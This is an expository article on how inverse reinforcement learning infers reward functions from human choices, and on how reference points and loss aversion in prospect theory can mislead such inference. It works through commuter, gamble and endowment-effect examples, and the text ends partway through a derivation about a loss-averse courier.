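# Loss aversion, reference points and the rewards inferred from human choices

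## How programs infer what people want from their choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. It takes a record of behaviour, such as a driver's routes or a shopper's purchases, and produces a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes or steps by how much the person wants them. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and the program finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. Economists have worked on the inverse problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and show that they have arrived at nearly the same mathematics.

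Programmers infer rewards because they often cannot write them down. A chess program can score 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, add that for tasks like grasping an object safely or speaking politely, it is extremely hard to write a reward that a program cannot maximise in some unintended way. Demonstrating the task is usually easier. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is from Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and route recommendations based on it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

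### States, actions, rewards and policies

A commuter can drive to work by two routes. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear, which happens four mornings in five, and 60 minutes when it is jammed. The back road always takes 30 minutes.

A state is everything about the situation at a given moment that bears on the choice, such as where the car is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic looks. An action is something the commuter can do in that state, such as turning onto the motorway. Transition probabilities describe how the situation might change after an action, and here they include the one-in-five chance of a jam. The reward function scores what happens, perhaps at minus one point for each minute on the road. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so "back road on 70 mornings out of 100" is a simple policy. The learner can observe states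 and actions, and with enough data it can estimate the transition probabilities, but it never observes the reward.

### From rewards to choices

To infer a person's reward function from their choices, a program must make an assumption about how the person turns that reward function into behaviour. This process is called the planner, and it may or may not be rational.

The usual starting point is expected utility, the theory that people choose the option whose probability-weighted average utility is highest. For an action a with possible outcomes o:

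EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

If utility is minus the travel time in minutes, the motorway comes to 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28 and the back road to −30, so the commuter should take the motorway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, philosophers discuss the theory as an account of how people should choose, while classical economics often used it to describe how they do choose. Reward inference relies on the second use, with reward in place of utility.

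Taken strictly, the theory breaks down on real data. A perfect maximiser takes the motorway every morning, so a single trip on the back road would rule out every reward function that puts the motorway ahead. Researchers therefore add randomness. In the Boltzmann-rational model, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to unify many kinds of human feedback, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected reward:

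P(a) = exp(β · E[r | a]) / Σ exp(β · E[r | b])

The sum runs over all the available options b. When a person makes a series of choices, the expected reward of an action also includes the later rewards it leads to. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the commuter picks at random. At β = 0.5 the commuter chooses the motorway, with its two-minute advantage, on 73% of mornings, and at β = 5 the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to one.

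People who use this formula disagree about where the randomness comes from. Econometricians usually assume that the commuter always picks the best option, but that each option carries an extra bonus or penalty that changes daily and that outsiders can't see, such as a parcel to drop off on the way. If these hidden extras follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly this formula, and β is the inverse of their spread. Some work in machine learning treats the randomness as error instead. Jeon and colleagues derive the same formula for a person whose choices are, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. For one-off choices, no amount of data can show which account is right, because both give identical probabilities. They still differ on whether an occasional trip on the back road is what the commuter wanted that day or a mistake.

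With only two options, a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the numerator gives

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [r(a) − r(b)]))

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard tool for learning from pairwise comparisons. Developers of language models use it to train a reward model on raters' judgments of which of two responses is better, a procedure that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the choice probabilities. Doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them either, so β can be set to 1 without loss of generality as long as it is the same for every choice.

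The formula applies to much more than comparisons. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have shown, and switching a robot off as a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. If the formula systematically misdescribes people, the error will affect what programs infer from most of their evidence about rewards.

### Fitting a reward to the record

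The most common way to fit a reward is maximum likelihood. For each candidate reward function, the learner computes how probable the observed choices would have been if that candidate were true, and it keeps the candidate under which they are most probable. In practice it adds up logarithms:

log L(r) = Σ log P(observed choice | r)

Suppose that the commuter took the back road on 70 mornings out of 100. If a candidate gives the back road probability p, the log-likelihood is 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.7. Now suppose the reward has one unknown, a bonus s for the pleasantness of the back road, and fix β at 0.5. For p to equal 0.7, the back road's total reward must be higher by ln(0.7/0.3) / 0.5, or about 1.7 points. The back road is two points worse on time, so s must be about 3.7, which means that its pleasantness is worth about 3.7 minutes of driving.

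If people choose by the assumed formula and the true reward is among the candidates, this procedure recovers the true choice probabilities as data accumulate.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose. It produces no error message. Maximum likelihood still returns an answer, and the econometrician Halbert White worked out which one. In the words of Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's monograph, what remains is "convergence to the best approximation to the truth". The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for a choice between two options is

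d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the true probability of a choice and q the predicted one.

If the model of the commuter leaves out the scenery bonus, so that only minutes count, and the learner fits β, every positive β gives the slower back road a probability below 50%. The closest the model can get to 70% is therefore 50%, at β = 0. That fit describes someone who chooses a road at random each morning, though this commuter has a clear preference.

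Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that Bradley-Terry fitting minimises the average divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighting each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. With enough data, these weights do not matter if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, because one reward fits every pair. Otherwise, the inferred reward depends on which pairs people were asked to compare and how often.

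That dependence can cause the best option to be ranked last. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, fitting a reward only implicitly. They construct a case with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number, which near its starting point can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, the fit sets α close to 1 to get that pair right. The second response, which is truly the best, then receives the lowest reward. This happens even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The error here comes from the limited set of rewards the model can express, while a learner that overlooks loss aversion has the wrong planner.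 The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues covers both cases because it concerns only the true and predicted probabilities.

How much harm a wrong planner does is partly an empirical question. Skalse and Abate consider the standard models of behaviour misspecified in most real situations, though their theorems show that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to at least moderate errors. *Human irrationality* (2021), however, found a large effect in simulations on randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. A learner that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice inferred rewards far worse than one that knew how the simulated person departed from rationality. In many cases, knowing the type of irrationality was enough, even if the learner had its strength wrong.

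### Why transfer is the test

Transfer means using a reward inferred in one situation to predict or make choices in another. It is the main reason to infer a reward, because a learner that only had to repeat past behaviour in familiar conditions could copy the policy instead.

In the reward function fitted to the commuter's choices, the scenery is worth 3.7 minutes. She might instead not care about scenery but hate jams, with each jam lowering her reward by 18.5 points on top of the lost time. With a jam on one morning in five, that averages 3.7 points per motorway trip, so both reward functions predict that she takes the back road on 70 mornings out of 100. Suppose the city then rebuilds the motorway so that every trip takes 28 minutes, the same as the old average. The scenery reward function still predicts the back road on 70% of mornings, but the one based on jams now predicts it on 27%.

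A reward with even less content would have fitted the choices just as well. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. At β = 1, rewards of log 0.7 for the back road and log 0.3 for the motorway reproduce the commuter's record perfectly, yet they contain nothing about minutes, jams or scenery. Some differences between rewards that fit equally well are harmless, and which ones is known from theorems, but that guarantee can fail once the transition probabilities change. A self-driving car whose reward mixes people's preferences with the conditions of city traffic may drive well in the city and fail on country roads. Fu and colleagues tested a simulated four-legged robot after disabling two of its legs. It failed completely when trained by a method whose learned reward was tied to the training conditions,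 but it learned to crawl with a reward that their own method had separated from those conditions.

Rewards inferred in one setting sometimes predict behavior in another. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. Such predictions depend on the model's assumptions being at least roughly right, and a good fit to the original data cannot show that they are.

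More data of the same kind will not help either. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, compares the situation to fitting a straight line to a curve, where the slope depends on which part of the curve the points came from, however many there are. A reward is a hidden variable, and a model can predict what someone does accurately while inferring the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Owain Evans applied this argument to inverse reinforcement learning, using the example of someone who spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that this person loves dull work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A learner that understands the goal but makes small errors about the plan can easily score lower, so choosing between them by accuracy would select the wrong reward. The mistake becomes apparent when a shortcut to the goal becomes available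 and the person takes it.

In their other example, which they ran, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a learner that assumed optimal choice plus random noise inferred with high confidence that she did not care about the task. When she finished it after all, the estimate returned to roughly its starting point, because under the learner's assumptions only heavy noise could explain the whole sequence. A learner that allowed for procrastination never inferred with confidence that she did not care.

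Failure to transfer to new situations can show that an inferred reward is wrong, but behaviour alone may not settle whether a reward that does transfer is what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfect treatment existed. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but it may still be false.

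Loss aversion can violate two assumptions in the standard learner. The first is that people value outcomes on a fixed scale, so a 30-minute drive is worth the same whatever the driver expected and however someone described it. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of gains and losses, contradicts this. The second is that departures from the best choice are random, with no consistent bias that the reward leaves out. A commuter violates both assumptions if she judges every trip against the half hour she planned for and minds arriving late more than she enjoys arriving early.

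## Reference points and loss aversion in human choice

Reference dependence means that people value the same outcome differently depending on the level they compare it with, called the reference point. Loss aversion means that falling short of that level matters more than exceeding it by the same amount. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) built both ideas into prospect theory, an account of risky choice they offered as an alternative to expected utility theory.

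Reference points and loss aversion can each occur without the other. Suppose the commuter gains a point for every minute she is faster than planned and loses a point for every minute she is slower. A 30-minute drive scores +10 if she planned for 40 minutes and −10 if she planned for 20, so she has a reference point but no loss aversion. Her choices would never reveal the reference point, because changing her plan changes every route's score by the same amount. A reference point affects choices only if the scores for gains and losses are curved or have different slopes.

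Kahneman and Tversky used two questions to show that people's choices depend on their reference point. One group imagined receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In that group, 84% took the certain 500. The other group imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69% of them gambled. Both groups chose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. Loss aversion cannot explain why the two majorities chose differently, since the first group faced only gains and the second only losses.

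The opposite case is a tenant who owes $1,000 in rent. Each dollar he falls short of $1,000 hurts him twice as much as each dollar above it helps, because he might be evicted. This threshold stays at $1,000 whatever he expected to earn and however anyone describes his pay, whereas in prospect theory it would move with the reference point. A given income is always worth the same to him, so an ordinary reward function with a kink at $1,000 would describe him correctly.

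### The gain-loss function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, divide a choice into two phases. In the framing phase, people form a picture of the options, including what counts as a gain and what as a loss. In the valuation phase, they score the options as framed. The gain-loss function v turns each difference x from the reference point into a felt value:

v(x) = x^a  if x ≥ 0

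v(x) = −λ · (−x)^b  if x < 0

The exponents a and b set the curvature. Below 1, they produce diminishing sensitivity: each further dollar of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Loss aversion is the factor λ, and λ = 1 means that there is none. For a bet that wins x with probability p and otherwise loses y, the total is

V = w⁺(p) · v(x) + w⁻(1 − p) · v(−y)

where w⁺ and w⁻ are weighting functions that replace the stated probabilities with the weight people actually give them.

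Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. With these numbers, a gain of $100 is worth 57.5 and a loss of $100 is worth −129.5. Leaving probability weighting aside, a person would need a prize of about $251 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that the 2.25 is a median from only 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who made their choices without real money at stake. Researchers still use it in simulations of financial markets.

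If a and b differ in this formula, λ depends on the unit of measurement. A person with a = 0.9, b = 0.8 and λ = 2 when amounts are in dollars has λ = 3.2 when the same amounts are in cents, even though her choices are the same. Setting a equal to b removes the problem. Definitions of loss aversion also vary. Kahneman and Tversky first required a loss to outweigh an equal gain at every size, and later compared a loss and a gain of one unit. Köbberling and Wakker compared the slopes of the curve just below and just above the reference point.

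However λ is defined, estimating it from risky choices requires bets that mix gains and losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of every option equally and cancels out of the comparison, and if every outcome is a gain, λ doesn't enter the calculation at all.

### What loss aversion is easily confused with

In expected utility theory, risk aversion comes from a smoothly curved utility of total wealth. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 might be risk averse in this sense or loss averse. Adding $100 to every outcome helps tell the two explanations apart. The choice is then between $100 for certain and an even chance of nothing or $210. A person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), with no curvature and a reference point at her present wealth, refuses the first bet but accepts the second, because it contains no losses and averages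 $105. Someone who refused the first because of curved utility would almost certainly refuse the second too, because $100 hardly changes her wealth.

Curved utility is also an implausible explanation for refusing small bets, because it implies far more caution about large bets than people show. Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

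A choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 separates the effect of diminishing sensitivity from that of loss aversion. If λ is 2 and the value curve is otherwise straight, the two options are equally bad. With an exponent of 0.88, the sure loss has a value of −237λ and the gamble −218λ, so the model predicts that people will gamble at any value of λ.

Kahneman and Tversky illustrated probability weighting by asking people to choose between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000. Both options have the same average payoff and neither involves a loss. Diminishing sensitivity favours the certain 5 pounds, yet 72% of respondents preferred the gamble, as though the chance of winning were much larger than one in a thousand. Professionals distort probabilities as well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two problems about the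 next day's Dow Jones index. The problems were identical except that in one, both options also paid $25,000 if the index rose by less than 30 points. Expected utility theory implies that this shared payment cannot affect the choice, but 68% chose the safer option when it was included and 77% chose the riskier one when it was not.

Inertia is a tendency to leave things as they are, whatever the gains and losses. In *A Psychological Law of Inertia and the Illusion of Loss Aversion* (2006), Gal offered people the chance to swap a quarter minted in one city for one minted in another. Most kept the coin they had. The two coins buy the same things, so it is hard to see what they would have lost by swapping. When people must actively choose whether to take or decline an even bet, loss aversion predicts that they will decline, while inertia makes no prediction.

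### Where the reference point comes from

We cannot predict choices from the functions v and w until we specify the reference point, the outcome counted as zero. Tversky and Kahneman conceded in 1992 that "no formal theory of framing is available", and researchers have since proposed several candidates.

The most common reference point is the status quo, meaning what a person has now. It is easy to observe, and in laboratory experiments with money it usually means measuring gains and losses from zero dollars. Three-quarters of the estimates for which Brown and colleagues recorded a reference point set it there.

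A goal can also serve as a reference point. In *Reference dependence*, Collins retells an example from 1999 about Sally and Trish, who usually do 25 sit-ups. One day each stops, exhausted, after 35. Sally is pleased because she had aimed for 31, while Trish is disappointed because she had aimed for 39. If their reference point were their usual 25, they would be equally happy, since both did ten more than that.

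#### Recent experience

People and animals also judge a reward against what they have recently been getting. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Humans and Rats* (2026), by the neuroscience institute INCIA. Both species learned about options in rich and poor contexts, which paid at different rates. A final test then recombined the options and included choices between equally good ones. Humans and rats preferred whatever had been best in its original context, and sometimes passed over better options to get it. A learning model that compares each outcome with the average reward of its context fitted the choices best. The effect can occur without a loss, because the subjects had learned relative values and kept using them in a setting where they were wrong.

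*Lateral orbitofrontal cortex promotes trial-by-trial learning of risky, but not spatial, biases* (Constantinople, Piet and colleagues, 2019) describes a task in which rats choose between two offers of water. A rat pokes its nose into a central port and hears clicks from each side, whose rate signals how much water that side offers, from 6 to 48 microlitres. Light flashes signal the probability of getting it. One side is always certain and the other is usually risky. The 36 trained rats averaged 368 trials a day and mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. After winning a gamble, however, they were more likely to gamble again, especially if the win had been unlikely, even though each trial was independent of the last. Losing a gamble did not change their willingness to take risks.

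*An Analysis of Decision under Risk in Rats* (Constantinople, 2019) applied prospect theory to this kind of choice. The paper names three human biases (distorted probabilities, loss aversion and reference dependence) and reports that rats showed many of the same ones. It also found that the rats' choices shifted with the history of trials, which fixed preferences would not allow. A reinforcement learning model reproduced both patterns by updating its estimates with each outcome's subjective value, as defined by prospect theory, instead of the amount of water. In *Distinct value computations support rapid sequential decisions*, 291 rats could wait for a delayed drink or give up and start again. How long they waited for a given volume depended on how generous the current block of trials was.

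Even in a simple animal experiment, researchers have to guess the reference point. *Relative Gains, Losses, and Reference Points in Probabilistic Choice in Rats* (2015) considers a lever that sometimes delivers four food pellets and sometimes none. A small but positive payout is a loss if rats compare each result with the lever's average, but a gain if they compare it with getting nothing.

#### The wording of the question

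Framing means describing the same outcomes in different ways, which can move the reference point. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72%. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

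"Saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" sets it at zero deaths. With exponents of 0.88, saving 200 for certain scores 106 and the gamble scores 93. In the other version, the certain deaths score −195λ and the gamble −186λ. Both scores are multiplied by λ, so it cancels, as it did with the imagined bonuses. The disease problem therefore demonstrates a moving reference point together with diminishing sensitivity, although it is often cited as evidence for loss aversion.

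Klein and colleagues replicated the result in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), but the effect was roughly half as large as the original. Researchers also dispute whether the two descriptions mean the same thing. Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), found that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain programme better than its counterpart in the other version. When he wrote "exactly 200", the effect disappeared. At least part of the shift may therefore come from how people interpreted the wording.

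#### Expectations

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 would therefore experience a $10,000 loss. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither has lost anything she owned.

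Their formula has two parts:

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is the outcome and r the reference outcome. The function m is ordinary utility, which does not depend on expectations, and μ has the general shape of v but applies to differences in utility. With several goods, or with goods and money, the person compares each one separately with its reference level and adds up the results. Because the model measures losses in utility, it explains why people mind risking a $10 bill more than a paper clip.

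Expectations are often uncertain, so the model compares each possible outcome with each outcome the person thought possible, and weights each comparison by its probability:

U(F | G) = Σ F(c) · G(r) · u(c | r)

where F gives the probabilities of the actual outcomes, G those the person expected, and the sum runs over all pairs of c and r. To see how it works, let m(c) equal the amount in dollars, and let μ count gains once and losses twice. Receiving $50 is then worth 100 to someone who expected nothing, 50 to someone who expected exactly $50, and −50 to someone who expected $100. For someone who expected an even chance of $0 or $100, it feels half like a $50 gain and half like a $50 loss, and comes to 50 + 25 − 50 = 25.

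The model would predict little if people could expect anything. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore require a personal equilibrium, in which a person expects only what she would choose to do once she held that expectation. If there are several, they assume she settles on the one she likes best. When nothing is uncertain, this leads her to choose whatever maximises ordinary utility, so loss aversion affects her behaviour only under uncertainty. A shopper who thought she would probably buy a pair of shoes has become attached to them and will pay more, whereas one who expected a low price experiences a high one as a loss and will pay less. Their follow-up, *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, similarly predicts that people who expected to take a risk are less averse to it than people who are surprised by it.

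Kőszegi and Rabin argue that nearly all the evidence for the status quo as the reference point also fits their theory, because participants in those experiments had good reason to expect to keep what they had. Separating the theories requires changing expectations while holding ownership constant. Ericson and Fuster did this in *Expectations as Endowments* (2011) by giving people an item and varying the chance that they could exchange it. People with a lower chance of being able to exchange the item were more likely to want to keep it. However, *Is the Endowment Effect an Expectations Effect?* (2014), by Heffetz and List, reported two similar experiments that found no support for an expectations effect.

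#### Different people, different reference points

No single rule for setting the reference point fits everyone. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, in *Searching for the Reference Point* (2020), offered people gambles worth up to a week's salary and inferred which rule each person followed. The most common reference points were the status quo and the security level, which is the most a person can be sure of getting from the options offered. The researchers found little support for expectations as the reference point. *Reference-Point Theory* (2023) assumes a different rule, that people compare a gamble with a sure option. Someone choosing between a sure $500 and an even chance of $250 or $750 would then see $250 as a loss, even though she would still gain money. The method estimates people's sensitivity to gains and losses from their ratings of how each outcome would feel. It then classifies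 them as loss averse or as "gain seeking", for whom the extra $250 matters more than the missing $250.

These rules affect what an analyst can learn about λ. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) fits six of them to each person's choices among gambles with only positive outcomes. If the reference point is zero, the data contain no losses and λ has no effect on the calculation. Under the other five rules, some of the same payments count as losses, so λ can be estimated. The assumed reference point can therefore determine whether a set of choices contains any evidence of loss aversion.

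### Mugs and the endowment effect

Loss aversion should also appear in choices that involve no risk. If giving up an object is a loss and acquiring it a gain, owners should value it more than non-owners do. Economists call this the endowment effect.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave coffee mugs, priced at $6 in the university bookstore, to half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let them trade with the rest. They handed out the mugs at random, so about half of the mugs should have gone to students who valued them less than some student without one, which implies 11 trades. The students made only four, one, two and two trades in four rounds. The median owner would not sell for less than $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. The same students had earlier traded tokens with a fixed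 cash value, and those markets worked almost exactly as theory predicts, so transaction costs and confusion about the trading rules do not seem to explain why so few mugs were traded.

Buyers had to part with money, which might itself have felt like a loss, so a further experiment added choosers, who did not own a mug and stated, for various sums, whether they would rather receive the mug or the money. Like sellers, choosers would go home with either a mug or cash. Sellers' median price was $7.12, while choosers' was $3.12, close to the buyers' $2.87. This suggests that the gap between sellers and buyers came mainly from reluctance to give up the mug. In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989), Knetsch tested for the same reluctance without using prices. He gave some students a mug and others a large chocolate bar, and nearly nine in ten of each group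 declined to swap, although students who could choose between the two split 56% to 44% in favour of the mug.

Inertia explains Knetsch's result as easily as loss aversion does, since keeping the object required no action. Plott and Zeiler raised a different objection in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap* (2005). Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay to get something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up. Plott and Zeiler suspected that people bring bargaining habits into the laboratory and do not understand that stating their true value is the best strategy. When they trained participants in the pricing mechanism, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared.

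Isoni, Loomes and Sugden repeated the procedure in a 2011 comment and again found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. They did find a gap for lotteries, with the same training and anonymity, so misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation. Kőszegi and Rabin's theory suggests another reason why the effect appears in some cases and not others. Merchants do not treat intended sales as losses, so the effect should disappear among people who expect to trade. Even if its cause is uncertain, the gap matters for a learner that infers rewards from prices, because a buyer and a seller of the same mug would appear to value it very differently.

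### How large λ is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the largest compilation of estimates of λ, with 607 values from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. It puts the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, a range that excludes both 1 and the traditional 2.25. The raw median is lower, at 1.69, because a few very large estimates pull up the mean. About 94% of the reported values are above 1.

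Selective publication may have inflated these numbers. Unpublished papers reported values about 0.27 lower on average, or roughly 1.7, although the difference was not statistically significant. Standard tests for publication bias work poorly here because λ cannot fall below zero. Brown and colleagues also left out studies of buying and selling prices, since most of those had not set out to estimate λ, so their average provides almost no evidence about the mug experiments.

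Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found a much lower average λ of 1.31 across 19 estimates, as Brown and colleagues report. Walasek's team refitted the original data from published experiments on mixed gambles, using one version of prospect theory with the same curvature for gains and losses. This makes the estimates easier to compare because λ has the same meaning in each, whereas Brown and colleagues averaged numbers from different formulas. But 19 estimates are few, and they varied widely. A person with no curvature or probability weighting would need a prize of $131 to risk $100 on a coin toss if λ were 1.31, and $196 if it were 1.955.

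Neither average describes a particular person. According to Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018), loss aversion varies considerably between individuals but is stable in each of them over time. It is generally higher when the stakes are larger and the choice is not repeated, and experience reduces it without eliminating it. It is also difficult to measure in one person. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) used a common method, in which subjects go through a list of lotteries with increasing possible losses and λ is estimated from the point where they stop accepting. On each of two lists, more than a quarter of the subjects switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting, which no fixed λ can explain. The experimenters dropped anyone without a clear switching point on either list.

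### Whether loss aversion exists

In *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the questions from the original 1979 prospect theory paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results matched the original on 94% of the items, though often with smaller effects. But almost all of the 1979 questions involved only gains or only losses, so the replication tests the curvature, the reference point and the probability weights, and provides almost no evidence about the loss aversion coefficient λ.

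Gal and Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. They attribute the endowment effect and the preference for the status quo to inertia, and say that in studies of risky bets, losses outweigh gains only in some conditions. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion* (2019), reaches a similar conclusion about the endowment effect but considers risky bets better evidence, at least when the stakes are material. Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann replied in *Loss Aversion Has Moderators, But Reports of Its Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2020). In five samples totalling 17,720 people, they found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, though less of it among people who knew more. Car buyers who understood fuel economy, for example, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about other features.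 A general reluctance to act would not vary by feature in this way. These results support loss aversion as a common tendency but undermine the idea that each person has a single λ.

Another challenge is that measured loss aversion may depend on the range of amounts in an experiment. Most studies offer larger gains than losses, since participants would otherwise refuse nearly everything. Walasek and Stewart, in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2015), suspected that people judge each amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. A $20 loss is the worst possible if losses stop at $20, but near the middle if they go up to $40. When gains ran to $40 and losses to $20, participants appeared loss averse. This apparent loss aversion vanished when the ranges were equal and reversed when losses ran higher than gains.

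André and de Langhe disputed this in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal* (2021). Changing the ranges also changed the bets, so Walasek and Stewart had estimated λ from different bets in each group. When André and de Langhe compared only the bets that all groups had seen, the pattern disappeared. That removes the best evidence that experimenters can eliminate loss aversion at will. It also means that two analysts could infer different values of λ from people with identical preferences because they asked about different bets.

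The most recent dispute is about how to interpret these choices. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, compared lotteries with riskless "mirrors" of them. A lottery might pay the contents of one box drawn at random from 100, of which ten hold $25 and the rest nothing. Its mirror pays the average of all 100 boxes, which is $2.50 for certain. People valued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, showing apparent probability weighting and loss aversion even though the mirrors involved no risk or possibility of loss. People who showed these patterns more strongly with lotteries also showed them more strongly with mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

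Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from the three-quarters of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. These participants also ranked a plainly worse option above a better one five to ten times as often as in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors correctly. Oprea replied that some of the criticisms refute claims he never made. Excluding people who fail a comprehension test is also not obviously right, because if complexity causes the anomalies, it should affect those people most. But the reanalysis weakens the inference from mirrors to ordinary lotteries, since someone who misunderstood a mirror may have taken it for a lottery.

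Neither side denies that people choose as if losses counted for more than gains. In a reply to the Data Colada blog, Oprea says his paper does not do away with prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour whose cause was always unclear. Wakker (2025) goes further in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, arguing that the mirrors support loss aversion and probability weighting, and that complexity is part of the explanation. If so, λ can describe a person's choices accurately even when it reflects difficulty with the arithmetic more than a dislike of losing.

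## What a learner infers when the reference point stays fixed

Suppose a courier cares only about money and every dollar is worth one point to her, however many she already has, so her true reward function is a straight line. But when she chooses, she compares each outcome with zero, meaning no change in what she has, and counts losses double (λ = 2). Without curvature or probability weighting, her gain-loss function v(x) is x for gains and 2x for losses.

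The person's reference point is always zero change, so wording and expectations don't affect her choices. A learner that doesn't account for her loss aversion can still infer badly wrong rewards, but only when it has to average outcomes by their probabilities or add them up over time.

### Certain outcomes on one scale

When the courier chooses between guaranteed sums of money, her loss aversion does not stop a learner from ranking them correctly. The function v always rises, so it puts larger sums above smaller ones, just as her true reward does. With β = 1, she chooses a gain of $1 over nothing 73% of the time, and nothing over a loss of $1 88% of the time. From these percentages, a Boltzmann-rational learner infers rewards of 1 for the gain, 0 for nothing and −2 for the loss. The true reward for the loss is −1, but a program that only has to pick the best of several guaranteed sums needs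 only their order, which the learner gets right.

### A curve fitted to one gamble

When the choices are gambles, the spacing between rewards matters. An even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 is worth ½ · 200 − ½ · 2 · 100 = 0 to the courier, so she is indifferent to it and takes it half the time. A learner that assumes reward is linear in money values the same gamble at $50, and it can explain her indifference only by setting β to 0, as if she chose at random.

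A more flexible learner can explain her caution by curved utility. Economists often use the curve

u(w) = −exp(−a · w)

where w is total wealth and a sets how cautious the person is. For the courier to be indifferent, her present utility must equal the average of the two possible results:

u(w) = ½ · u(w + 200) + ½ · u(w − 100)

Dividing both sides by u(w) removes her wealth from the equation:

1 = ½ · exp(−200a) + ½ · exp(100a)

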